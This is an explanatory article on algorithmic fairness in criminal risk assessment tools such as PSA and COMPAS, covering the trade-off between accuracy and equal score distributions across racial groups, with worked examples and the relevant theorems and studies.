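# Should criminal risk scores be equally distributed across racial groups, and when should accuracy give way?

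## What does it mean for risk scores to be distributed equally across racial groups?

Criminal risk assessment tools use statistics to estimate a person's chance of being arrested again, or of missing a court date, over a set period. Judges, probation officers and parole boards in the United States consult them when deciding whether to hold someone before trial, what sentence to impose, how closely to supervise someone in the community and when to release a prisoner. Youth courts use them too. Several of these tools give Black people higher scores on average than white people. Courts and developers can accept that difference or adjust the scores to shrink it, which usually makes the scores less accurate.

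*The Limits of Computation in Solving Equity Trade-Offs in Machine Learning* (Russell, 2021) describes how most criminal risk tools work. At a legal decision point, staff enter a person's legal history and other information, and the tool returns a prediction about a future legal event. That event may be a new charge, a breach of probation rules or, for young people, a failure to obey their parents. Predictions cover periods ranging from a few days to about two years.

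American courts use risk scores widely, and their use is growing. All 58 of California's trial courts include them in the reports that judges read before deciding on pretrial release, and local agencies produced 191,381 such reports between July 2024 and June 2025, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026). Thirty-seven of the state's counties use, or are moving to, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a free tool that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed from about 750,000 case records. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide. It is used for hundreds of thousands of assessments a year, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, published by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which supports courts using the tool. A study of seven counties, *Jurisdictional Resource Factors Influencing Adoption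 and Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* (2025), describes American justice systems as "increasingly adopting" such tools. Risk scores are also used beyond pretrial release. An older survey of the states, the Office of Justice Programs' *National Scan Policy and Practice Risk Assessment*, covered six stages from pretrial to probation and found that a large majority of states required a tool at one or more of them.

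### From record to decision

The PSA's scoring formula is public, so anyone can work through an example. Suppose a 21-year-old man is arrested for shoplifting while an earlier charge is pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction but no felony or violent convictions, and he has never served a sentence of incarceration. He missed one court date last year.

The point tables in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him 2 points towards "new criminal arrest" for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanour and 1 for the missed hearing. His total of 7 points out of a possible 13 converts to a score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. The same record gives him a 4 out of 6 for failure to appear in court, and no "violence flag".

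The Center for Effective Public Policy's *Smart Justice* (2025) reports that, in the national data behind the tool, 55% of people with a score of 5 were not arrested while on release, compared with 91% at score 1 and 47% at score 6. These are unweighted averages, and a given county's rates may differ. The man's score of 5 therefore corresponds to roughly a 45% chance of a new arrest. If he were 23 with the same record, he would have 5 points, which convert to a score of 4 and a chance of about 32%.

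Each jurisdiction sets its own policy for using the score in a release conditions matrix, a grid that pairs scores with conditions such as check-ins or electronic monitoring. The judge considers the score alongside the police report and the lawyers' arguments, and may depart from the grid.

The stakes can be higher at sentencing. COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (now equivant), scores people from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, describes the case of Paul Zilly, who was convicted in Wisconsin of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. After looking at Zilly's COMPAS scores, which he called "about as bad as it could be", the judge rejected the deal and imposed two years in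 state prison.

Neither the PSA nor COMPAS takes race as an input. The PSA's nine factors cover age, the current charge, criminal history and past court attendance. None of the 137 questions in the COMPAS questionnaire is about race, and equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* points out that most of them concern a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. Leaving race out does not equalize scores across racial groups, because the inputs are more common in some groups than in others. Russell gives the example of a Missouri youth tool that counts whether a parent has been in prison.

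### The terms, on one example

Suppose a tool gives everyone a score of either 20% or 60% and labels any score of 50% or more "high risk". Group A and Group B have 100 people each. In Group A, 50 people score 20% and 50 score 60%. In Group B, 75 score 20% and 25 score 60%. If the scores turn out exactly right, police rearrest 40 people in Group A (10 low scorers and 30 high scorers) and 30 people in Group B (15 of each).

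| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | A number that ranks people by, or estimates, their chance of a recorded event such as rearrest within two years | 20% or 60% |
| Risk level and cut point | A band such as "high risk", and the score at which the band begins | "High risk" begins at 50% |
| Score distribution | The share of a group that receives each possible score | Group B: 75% of people score 20%, and 25% score 60% |
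| Equal distributions (also statistical, demographic or prediction parity) | Every score is equally common in each racial group | Would hold if 50 people in Group B scored 60%, as in Group A |
| Equal high-risk shares | The same fraction of each group has the high-risk label, whatever the exact scores | Would hold if 25 more people in Group B scored just 51% |
| Base rate | The share of a group for whom the recorded event occurs | 40% in Group A, 30% in Group B |
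| Accuracy | How closely scores match recorded outcomes | The label fits the outcome for 145 of the 200 people |
| Calibration within groups | Among people of each group with a score of 30%, about 30% go on to have the recorded event | At a score of 60%, police rearrest 30 of 50 people in Group A and 15 of 25 in Group B: 60% both times |
| False positive rate | Among people with no rearrest, the share with a high-risk label | 20 of 60 in Group A (33%), 10 of 70 in Group B (14%) |
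| False negative rate | Among people with a rearrest, the share with a low-risk label | 10 of 40 in Group A (25%), 15 of 30 in Group B (50%) |
| Single threshold | One cut point for everyone, whatever their race | 50% for both groups |
| Group-specific thresholds | Different cut points for different racial groups | 50% for Group A, 40% for Group B |
| Optimal transport | A method that changes one distribution into another while moving the values as little as possible | To give Group B the distribution of Group A, raise 25 people from 20% to 60% and leave the other 75 alone |

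Accuracy in this sense means only that scores match the record. If someone rated low-risk commits a burglary and escapes arrest, the rating still counts as accurate.

### Russell's question

Russell puts the question to the person who builds the model. Suppose a data scientist finds that a model is most accurate when score distributions differ greatly between racial groups. Should those differences "be embraced"? Or does the developer have a duty to give up some accuracy so that the distributions come closer together? (His own view is that no computation can answer this.)

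In the two-group example, the second option means raising 25 of Group B's low scorers, picked at random, to 60%. This makes the two distributions identical, but police still rearrest only 5 of those 25. In total, they rearrest 20 of the 50 people in Group B who now have a score of 60%, so that score corresponds to a 40% chance of rearrest in Group B and a 60% chance in the other group. Russell describes this as a general trade-off in which more similar distributions tend to go with less similar outcomes at each score.

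He asks separately whether racial groups have similar scores, similar risk levels and similar rates of being labeled high-risk. A racial gap in one of these measures can vanish or grow in the next. If groups have identical score distributions and the same threshold applies to all of them, their risk levels will also be identically distributed, though groups with identically distributed levels can still differ in their scores.

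A developer who checks only a chart of everyone's scores combined can miss a gap between racial groups. If one group's scores cluster at the low end and the other's at the high end, the combined chart may still look balanced.

Risk levels matter separately from scores because officials use levels to assign people to programmes, forms of supervision or cells. Someone has to choose the score at which each level starts, and Russell calls these cut points "more a facet of mission and values than of computation". On the COMPAS scale, scores from 1 to 4 all count as low risk, so two groups could have quite different scores but the same distribution of levels. A small difference in scores can also produce a large difference in levels. If 30 out of 100 people in one group score 4, 30 out of 100 in another score 5, and the remaining people have matching scores, the share of people above "low" is 30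 percentage points higher in the second group.

Equality can also be judged by the top label alone. In youth justice, "high risk" may mean removal from home, so Russell looks at both the chance that a member of a group gets the label and the group's share of all such labels. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports counts for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with medium and high scores combined as "higher risk". On the first measure, 58.8% of Black defendants had a higher-risk score, compared with 34.8% of white defendants. On the second, Black defendants made up 66% of those with a higher-risk score, compared with 51% of all defendants in the file.

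### The COMPAS dispute

Those Broward counts come from the best-known dispute about risk scores, which is easily confused with the one Russell raises. In 2016 ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in the county in 2013 and 2014 and checked who had a new arrest within two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a higher-risk score. Among those who did have a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased.

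Northpointe answered that its test was equally predictive for both groups. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. A higher-risk score therefore indicated about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. ProPublica accepted this in its reply, putting the rate at about 60% for each.

Both sides calculated correctly. ProPublica compared error rates and Northpointe compared something close to calibration, and when base rates differ, no imperfect tool can equalise both. The invented example shows the same conflict, since its scores are perfectly calibrated but the false positive rate is more than twice as high in Group A. In ProPublica's file, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Both are probably too high, because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in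 how the file was put together. Correcting it lowers the overall two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The mistake also distorts the figures Northpointe relied on, but it barely changes the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

The choice of cut point also affected the racial gap in false high-risk ratings, even though the scores stayed the same. ProPublica first counted scores of 5 or higher as high risk because, according to Northpointe's guide, medium and high scores both attract more attention from supervising agencies. With that cut point, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to receive a false high-risk rating. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10, they were three times as likely.

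ProPublica plotted the scores of 6,172 defendants and found that white defendants' scores were clustered at the low end, while Black defendants' scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10. It also noted that earlier studies had found higher average scores for Black people on a federal probation tool, and for ethnic minorities on the Level of Service Inventory, a widely used commercial tool. Because distributions alone do not account for differences in age or criminal history, ProPublica based its case on regressions and error rates instead, and most of the later debate focused on those measures too.

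An evaluator can check whether scores are equally distributed on the day the tool produces them, but must wait until the follow-up period ends to check error rates and calibration, which compare scores with what happened afterwards. A tool could also do perfectly on error rates and calibration and still distribute scores unequally. Suppose it gave the high-risk label to exactly those people whom police would go on to rearrest, who made up 40% of Group A and 30% of Group B. It would make no false positives or false negatives, and its labels would mean the same thing in both groups, which would resolve the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. Someone would still have to decide whether the gap between the two groups' high-risk shares was acceptable.

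## Why do accurate scores differ between groups, and what is the least that equalising can cost?

No real tool can predict exactly whom police will rearrest, but imperfect scores differ between groups for much the same reason that perfect ones would. If scores are calibrated within each group, each group's average score equals its base rate. Two groups with different base rates therefore cannot have the same score distribution unless the scores are miscalibrated for at least one of them. An exact formula gives the smallest loss of accuracy that equal distributions require, and a small invented example can illustrate both results.

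### Two groups with different mixes of risk

Suppose Groups A and B now have 1,000 people each. Everyone's true chance of rearrest is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6, and the tool's inputs reveal which. (The example takes rearrest records at face value, although they may reflect policing as well as behaviour.)

| True risk | People in A | People in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 300 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 400 |
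| Expected rearrests | 260 | 360 |
| Base rate | 26% | 36% |

The most accurate score for each person is that person's risk. Such scores are calibrated in both groups but not equally distributed, because a fifth of Group A and two-fifths of Group B score 0.6.

No other set of calibrated scores could be equally distributed either. The proof takes three lines:

1. If scores are calibrated within a group, police rearrest a fraction s of the members who score s, so the number of rearrests among those members equals the sum of their scores.
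2. Adding up over every score, the group's rearrests equal the sum of all its members' scores. Divide both by the size of the group, and its average score equals its base rate.
3. Two groups with the same score distribution have the same average score, so they must have the same base rate.

Calibrated scores in the example always average 0.26 in Group A and 0.36 in Group B. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) begin a longer proof with the first two steps. They also point out that when base rates differ, calibrated scores cannot even have equal averages, a weaker condition than equal distributions.

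The argument also covers tools like the PSA, because scores need not be percentages. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) assumes only that each score corresponds to the same rearrest rate in both groups. If we replace each score with that rate, the three lines apply as before.

Better information would not close the gap in averages. A crude tool that used only a person's group would give everyone in A a score of 0.26 and everyone in B a score of 0.36. The detailed tool gives people scores between 0.1 and 0.6. Both tools are calibrated, and both produce averages 10 percentage points apart. New inputs can change the shape of the two distributions a great deal, but the averages do not change as long as the scores stay calibrated.

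The crude tool also shows that calibrated scores can be poor ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a bank that scores loan applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If applicants from different racial groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated. The bank could still use them to turn away creditworthy minority applicants in high-risk areas.

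Real scores are not always calibrated within groups. In the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5. Calibrating the scores by gender would lower women's scores relative to men's.

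Equal base rates make it possible for calibrated scores to be equally distributed, but they do not guarantee it. A hypothetical Group C has 350 people at a risk of 0.1, 550 at 0.3 and 100 at 0.6. It has 260 expected rearrests, the same as Group A. But 20% of Group A scores 0.6, compared with 10% of Group C, so a tool that labels those people high risk labels twice as many people in Group A.

### How the well-known impossibility theorems differ

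Two theorems from the COMPAS dispute concern a conflict between having scores mean the same thing for each group and having errors fall equally on each group. People often cite them as proof that fair risk scores are impossible, but they don't concern the conflict between accuracy and equally distributed scores.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, looks at a single high-risk label. Her starting point is an equation that holds in any group:

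FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of people labelled high-risk whom police later rearrest. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

In the example, if everyone with a score of 0.6 gets the high-risk label, the PPV is 60% in both groups. The false positive rate is then 11% in A and 25% in B, and the false negative rate is 54% in A and 33% in B.

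Kleinberg and colleagues apply three conditions to the scores themselves. The scores should be calibrated within each group, people whom police rearrest should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people whom police do not rearrest. In the example, people with a rearrest average 0.40 in A and 0.48 in B, and people without one average 0.21 and 0.29, so the last two conditions fail.

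Suppose people without a rearrest have an average score of x in both groups, and people with one have an average score of y in both groups. Since a group's average score equals its base rate, Group A needs 0.74x + 0.26y = 0.26, and Group B needs 0.64x + 0.36y = 0.36. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone whom police will rearrest scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

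Perfect prediction would remove the differences in error rates but leave the score distributions unequal. The conflict between calibration and equal distributions is therefore simpler than the conflicts in the two theorems, and in this respect harder to avoid.

Equal distributions also conflict with equal error rates. The share of a group labelled high-risk is (1 − p) × FPR + p × (1 − FNR), where p is the group's base rate of rearrest, FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate. If two groups have equal high-risk shares and equal error rates but different base rates, FPR must equal 1 − FNR. People who will be rearrested are then no more likely to get the label than people who will not, so the label predicts rearrest no better than a lottery. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also concludes that the two goals are compatible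 only when base rates are equal or selection is random.

Smola and Smola trace conflicts of this kind to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and found that the definitions could not all hold at once. The two papers that proved the COMPAS-era theorems set equal distributions aside early on. Chouldechova calls parity in high-risk shares "a difficult criterion to motivate in the recidivism prediction setting", and Kleinberg and colleagues consider parity in average scores "often neither feasible nor desirable" in risk assessment. These are judgements about what is worth having, and neither paper proves them.

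### What equal detention costs

Counting rearrests is one way to measure the loss from resolving the mathematical conflict in either direction. Suppose a court uses the scores to decide whom to detain before trial, and nobody in detention can be rearrested. If the court releases all 2,000 people, it can expect 620 rearrests.

Corbett-Davies and Goel derive a risk cutoff from the benefits and harms of detention. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, the court should detain anyone with a risk of at least 0.5. In the example, the court would detain the 600 people with a risk of 0.6, 200 from Group A and 400 from Group B. It can expect 260 rearrests among the people it releases.

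Now suppose the court must detain equal numbers from each group and still has 600 places. It does best by detaining the 300 riskiest people in each. In Group B they all have a risk of 0.6. Group A has only 200 such people, so the court must add 100 with a risk of 0.3. In effect, it releases 100 people at 0.6 from B to detain 100 at 0.3 from A, and expected rearrests rise by 30. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the general point that the best rule with equal detention rates uses group-specific thresholds, which here are 0.3 in Group A and 0.6 in Group B. A lottery decides among people exactly at the threshold.

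| Places | Rule | Detained from A | Detained from B | Expected rearrests among people released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Everyone at 0.6 | 200 | 400 | 260 |
| 600 | The riskiest 300 in each group | 300 | 300 | 290 |
| 400 | A lottery among everyone at 0.6 | About 133 | About 267 | 380 |
| 400 | The riskiest 200 in each group | 200 | 200 | 380 |

With only 400 places, equal detention does not increase expected rearrests. Detaining any 400 of the 600 people at 0.6 leaves 380 expected rearrests, so the court can take 200 from each group. But this means detaining everyone at 0.6 in Group A and only half of those at 0.6 in Group B. Two people with the same risk then face different chances of detention because of their race, whereas a single lottery would give each a two-in-three chance.

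The extra risk among people released under equal detention does not simply grow with the number of places. With 800 places, it is zero again. The riskiest 400 people in Group B are all at 0.6 and the riskiest 400 in Group A include 200 at 0.3, but a court that ignored race would also have to fill its last 200 places with people at 0.3. The extra risk depends on where the detention threshold falls and how the two groups' risk distributions differ around it.

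The court also does not have to fill all 600 places. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, detaining people with a risk of 0.3 does more harm than good, so a court committed to equal numbers would do better to detain 200 people from each group than 300. Compared with the 0.5 cut point, the court would expect 30 more rearrests if it detained 300 from each group, or 120 more rearrests and 200 fewer detentions if it detained 200 from each.

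### The least cost in squared error

Counting rearrests requires a particular decision rule. Statisticians often measure the accuracy of the scores directly, using mean squared error, which is lower when scores are more accurate. For each person, they take the difference between the score and the outcome (1 for a rearrest, 0 for none), square it, and average the results over everyone.

Even a perfect estimate of risk leaves some error, because the outcome for a person with a risk of 0.3 is either 0 or 1. For someone whose risk is r and whose score is q, the expected squared error is r(1 − r) + (q − r)². The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the error added by moving the score away from the risk. In the example, accurate scores have a mean squared error of 0.171, all of it unavoidable.

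So the cheapest way to equalise is to move scores as little as possible, in the sense of the average squared movement. This is an optimal transport problem, and Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, solved it for any number of groups. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, found the same cost independently. For two groups it reduces to a short formula:

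least cost = p(1 − p) × W²

Here p is one group's share of the population, and W is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the two groups' distributions of accurate scores.

Suppose we order each group from lowest to highest risk and pair the people at the same position in each. The squared distance, W², is the average squared difference in risk between the paired people.

| Place in the line | Risk in A | Risk in B | Gap | New score for both |
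|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 301–500 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 501–600 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 601–800 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 801–1,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

A fifth of the pairs have a gap of 0.2 and another fifth a gap of 0.3, so W² = 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.026.

Pairing by rank is best because it minimises the total squared gap between paired scores. Suppose Group A has two people, with scores of 0.1 and 0.3, and Group B has two, with scores of 0.3 and 0.6. Pairing them by rank gives squared gaps of 0.04 and 0.09, a total of 0.13. Pairing the 0.1 with the 0.6 and the two 0.3s with each other gives a total of 0.25.

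The factor p(1 − p) comes from the choice of new score. Both members of a pair must end up with the same score, and the one that adds the least error is the average of their two risks, weighted by the size of each group. With groups of equal size, this is the midpoint, as in the last column of the table. The average squared change in score is then p(1 − p) times the squared gap. Here p is one half, so the smallest possible increase in mean squared error is 0.25 × 0.026 = 0.0065, from 0.171 to 0.1775.

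That is an increase of about 4%, which is small partly because most of the 0.171 would remain however good the scores were. A fairer comparison is with having no individual scores. If everyone had a score of 0.31, the overall base rate, mean squared error would be 0.2139. Accurate scores reduce that by 0.0429, and equalising loses about 15% of the reduction.

Squared error is also a poor guide to what happens in court. The same equalised scores could lead to 30 extra rearrests or none, depending on how many places are available. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) extends the method to other measures of error, which matters if overestimating someone's risk is worse than underestimating it.

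### What the new scores mean

Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) prove in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* that the adjustment never reverses the order of two people in the same group, and that it leaves the whole population's average score unchanged when the weights match the groups' sizes. In the example, the average stays at 0.31.

As in Russell's trade-off, however, the same score now corresponds to a different risk in each group. A score of 0.45 goes with a risk of 0.3 in Group A and 0.6 in Group B. A judge who knew how the adjustment worked and which group a defendant belonged to could undo it. Kleinberg and colleagues give this as a reason to want calibration, because without it decision-makers have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

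The tool also has to use each person's group, since the adjustment raises some scores in A and lowers some in B. The formula gives the smallest loss possible under any rule, including rules that use race, so a rule that ignored race could not do better.

Population shares affect both how far scores must move overall and how that movement is divided between the groups. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the groups are the same size. If Group B made up only 10% of the population, with the same mix of risks, the minimum average squared movement across the population would fall from 0.0065 to about 0.0023. But each new score would lie much closer to Group A's risk, so Group A's scores would barely change, while the average squared movement in Group B would be 0.021, more than three times as much as with equal groups. Chzhen and Schreuder note that a developer could choose other weights, such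 as equal weights for each group whatever its size, which would move the majority's scores further.

### Why tied scores require a lottery

The table of ranks doesn't show that some people with the same risk get different scores. In Group A, 500 people have a risk of 0.1, but 300 of them keep a score of 0.1 and the other 200 go up to 0.2. The tool has no information that distinguishes these people, so it has to choose the 200 at random. The same is true of the 400 people in Group B with a risk of 0.6, half of whom drop to 0.45.

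Chzhen and colleagues assume in their theorem that scores vary continuously, so ties never occur. For real data, their algorithm breaks ties by adding a tiny random number to each score. Le Gouic and colleagues allow randomised scores from the start, and their proof of the minimum loss of accuracy does not require continuous scores.

Tools with only a few possible scores, like the PSA, produce many ties. A court might reasonably object to a tool that gives defendants with identical records different scores by lot, but there is no good alternative in the example. A rule that gives tied people the same score and preserves the ranking within each group can divide Group A only after the 500th or 800th person and Group B only after the 300th or 600th. None of these points match, so the only way such a rule can equalise the distributions is to give everyone the same score. This adds 0.0429 to the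 squared error, more than six times as much as the lottery does.

### What going part of the way costs

A developer can also shrink the difference between the distributions without removing it, by moving every score the same fraction of the way towards its fully equalised value. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that no other set of scores has a smaller squared distance between groups for the same squared error.

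Moving half of the way costs only a quarter as much as moving all of it, because the cost depends on the square of the movement. In the example:

| Fraction of the way | Gap between average scores | Increase in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 0 |
| A quarter | 7.5 points | 0.0004 |
| Half | 5 points | 0.0016 |
| Three-quarters | 2.5 points | 0.0037 |
| All | 0 | 0.0065 |

The first quarter of the way to equal scores accounts for about 6% of the accuracy lost by equalising fully, and the last quarter for 44%. Chzhen and Schreuder state the result in terms of the squared distance, which makes the loss look smaller still. Halving the squared distance loses only about 8.5% as much accuracy as removing it, but this means moving only about 29% of the way, and the gap between average scores would still be about 7 points. A developer who reports having "halved the disparity"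 could mean the distance or the squared distance, and halving the distance loses about three times as much accuracy.

There are other ways to define a tolerable gap. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) works out which adjustment loses the least accuracy under three of them. With a limit on the Wasserstein-2 distance, every gap between matched ranks shrinks by the same proportion. With a limit on the average gap, each gap shrinks by the same amount, and gaps smaller than that amount disappear. With a limit on the largest gap, only gaps above the limit change. In the example, a limit of 0.15 at every rank would mean an accuracy loss of 0.00125 and leave a gap of 0.15 between the groups at places 301–500 and at places 601–800.

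All these losses are minimums that assume the developer knows everyone's true risk. Real developers must estimate risk from data, which adds error, so the loss measured on a real dataset may not match the formula.

A smaller difference in scores may not change anyone's treatment, either. Suppose the high-risk label begins at 0.5. Halfway to equality, the 200 people in Group B whose scores are being lowered from 0.6 have a score of 0.525, so they keep the label, and the high-risk shares remain at 20% in Group A and 40% in Group B. Just past two-thirds of the way, all 200 drop below 0.5 and the shares become equal at 20%. If the court detains everyone with the label, these 200 people then go free, although their risk has not changed, and expected rearrests rise from 260 to 380.

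## How are distributions made more similar, and how much accuracy has it cost?

A developer who wants more similar scores can change which inputs a model uses, the values of those inputs, how the model learns from them, or the cut points. Researchers have tried all of these on real records. Their estimates of the harm range from almost none to a 9% rise in violent crime, largely because the studies equalised different things and measured accuracy in different ways. The results are also historical, since the Florida data below date from 2013 to 2016 and the largest dataset covers arraignments from 2007 to mid-2015.

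### Leaving race out

Most tools already leave race out, but this rarely equalises scores across groups. Suppose the only input besides race is whether someone has a prior arrest, and 30% of Group A and 60% of Group B have one. If police rearrest 50% of people with a prior arrest and 20% of people without one in both groups, knowing someone's race doesn't improve the prediction. The average score is 29% in Group A and 38% in Group B whether or not the model uses race.

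Broward County seems close to this case. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues built a model of violent rearrest there and found that adding race did not improve its predictions. Yet a court that used the model to detain the riskiest 30% of defendants would have detained 39% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, partly because Black defendants were more likely to have prior arrests, which strongly predict new ones.

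Now suppose race does add something, because police rearrest Group B at rates 10 percentage points higher, with or without a prior arrest. Three models then give these scores:

| Model | Score with no prior arrest | Score with a prior arrest | Average in A | Average in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 20% in A, 30% in B | 50% in A, 60% in B | 29% | 48% |
| Omits race | 24% | 57% | 33.5% | 43.5% |
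| Learns with race, then treats everyone alike | 25% | 55% | 34% | 43% |

Omitting race cuts the gap between the averages from 19 points to 10. But a prior arrest now adds 33 points to a score when it should add only 30, because it partly stands in for belonging to Group B. Lawyers and statisticians call this a proxy effect. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* proposes two simple statistical corrections for it and tests them on pretrial data from New York City. The last row of the table shows one such correction. The model learns the effect of race separately, so that a prior arrest adds the right amount, and then uses the same value for race in everyone's score. This removes the proxy effect but barely changes the gap, because more people in Group B have a prior arrest.

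A developer can drop other inputs too, sometimes with very little loss of accuracy. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, found that information about defendants' neighbourhoods in Broward County hardly improved predictions but substantially widened the racial gap in scores. Criminal history is a harder case because it widens the gap but also accounts for much of the scores' accuracy.

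### Adjusting the inputs

The statisticians James Johndrow and Kristian Lum proposed keeping the inputs but changing their values so that they carry no information about race. For a single input, the adjustment can use rank. If someone has more prior arrests than 90% of their own racial group, the adjusted record shows the number at the 90th percentile of a distribution shared by all groups.

The method adjusts the inputs in order, each one among people who already match on the earlier ones. If it adjusted each input separately, combinations of inputs could still differ by race. Two groups could have the same distributions of adjusted age and adjusted number of arrests, while one has more people who are both young and often arrested. Once the inputs jointly carry no information about race, any score a model computes from them has the same distribution in every group.

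That guarantee is attractive to a developer who doesn't know what model a court will use, but achieving it may reduce accuracy more than necessary. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that an earlier method of this kind, which converts values to percentiles within each group, gives the best possible decisions with equal detention rates only if the developer applies it to the final risk scores. Applying it to the separate inputs can lead to worse decisions.

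*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) tests a milder adjustment on New York City bail cases. It removes only the racial differences between defendants who would behave the same way if released. For example, if Black defendants have on average half a conviction more than white defendants who are equally likely to miss court or face a new arrest, the method subtracts half a conviction from each Black defendant's count. Racial differences that go along with differences in behaviour on release stay in the data.

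Courts can't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. Arnold and colleagues used this variation to estimate what the detained defendants would have done.

A conventional model, trained only on defendants whom judges had released, gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The adjusted model removed that gap, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower. Arnold and colleagues call this a "rare 'free lunch'", but they attribute the gain to better information about detained defendants. A court could collect that information without adjusting for race, so the 12.1% doesn't measure how the racial adjustment alone affected accuracy. The method also isn't designed to equalize distributions,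 so average scores can still differ between groups if their misconduct rates differ.

### Constraints during training

A developer can also leave the inputs unchanged and constrain the training. Training normally searches for the weights that minimise error. A constraint limits that search to weights that keep the racial gap below a set level.

When a score is a weighted sum of inputs, you can find the racial gap in average scores by multiplying the gap in each input by its weight and adding the results. Suppose people in Group B average one more prior conviction than people in Group A but half a missed hearing fewer. If the most accurate score adds 4 points for a conviction and 2 for a missed hearing, Group B's average is 4 − 1 = 3 points higher. To close the gap, a missed hearing has to count twice as much as a conviction, for example by adding 4 points for a missed hearing and 2 for a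 conviction. The finished tool applies the same weights to everyone and doesn't use race as an input, but it is less accurate because it gives convictions too little weight and missed hearings too much. Arnold and colleagues derive the weights that lose the least accuracy under a constraint of this form, though theirs applies to the gap between people with the same potential for misconduct.

A constraint on average scores would not remove a difference like the one between Groups A and C earlier, which had the same average but different shares of people at the top of the scale.

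It also matters what a study compares the adjusted scores with. *A General Framework for Fair Regression* describes an experiment that used the Broward data and a random forest, a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees. The researchers trained the forest to imitate the COMPAS scores, then altered each tree to remove the difference between African American defendants and everyone else while keeping the new outputs as close as possible to the old ones. Closeness to the COMPAS scores doesn't show how accurately the adjusted scores predict rearrest.

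### Separate thresholds in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who changed only the cut points, give the clearest estimate of how much crime equalising could add. They used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from the file that ProPublica compiled, and asked what would have happened if a court had detained 30% of them, the share COMPAS rated medium or high risk for violence.

COMPAS scores are coarse and not tailored to the county, so the researchers trained their own model on defendants' age, sex and criminal record. They compared the two by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new violent arrest scores higher than a randomly chosen person without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Their model reached 0.75, against 0.73 for COMPAS.

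They then compared a single threshold with three rules that equalise something between Black and white defendants. They repeated the exercise on 100 random divisions of the data, each time setting thresholds on 70% of the defendants and measuring results on the rest. The averages were:

| What the rule equalises | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
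| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Detention rates among people with no later violent arrest | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Corbett-Davies and colleagues call the people in the middle column "low risk", meaning only that they fall below the single threshold. Since the number of detainees is fixed, each of them takes the place of someone with a higher risk. In a population the size of the whole file, the court would detain about 1,010 people. Equalising detention rates would replace roughly 170 of the people detained under a single threshold with people whom that threshold would release. The 9% is the relative difference in violent crime by released defendants between the two rules, not the share of released defendants who commit an extra crime.

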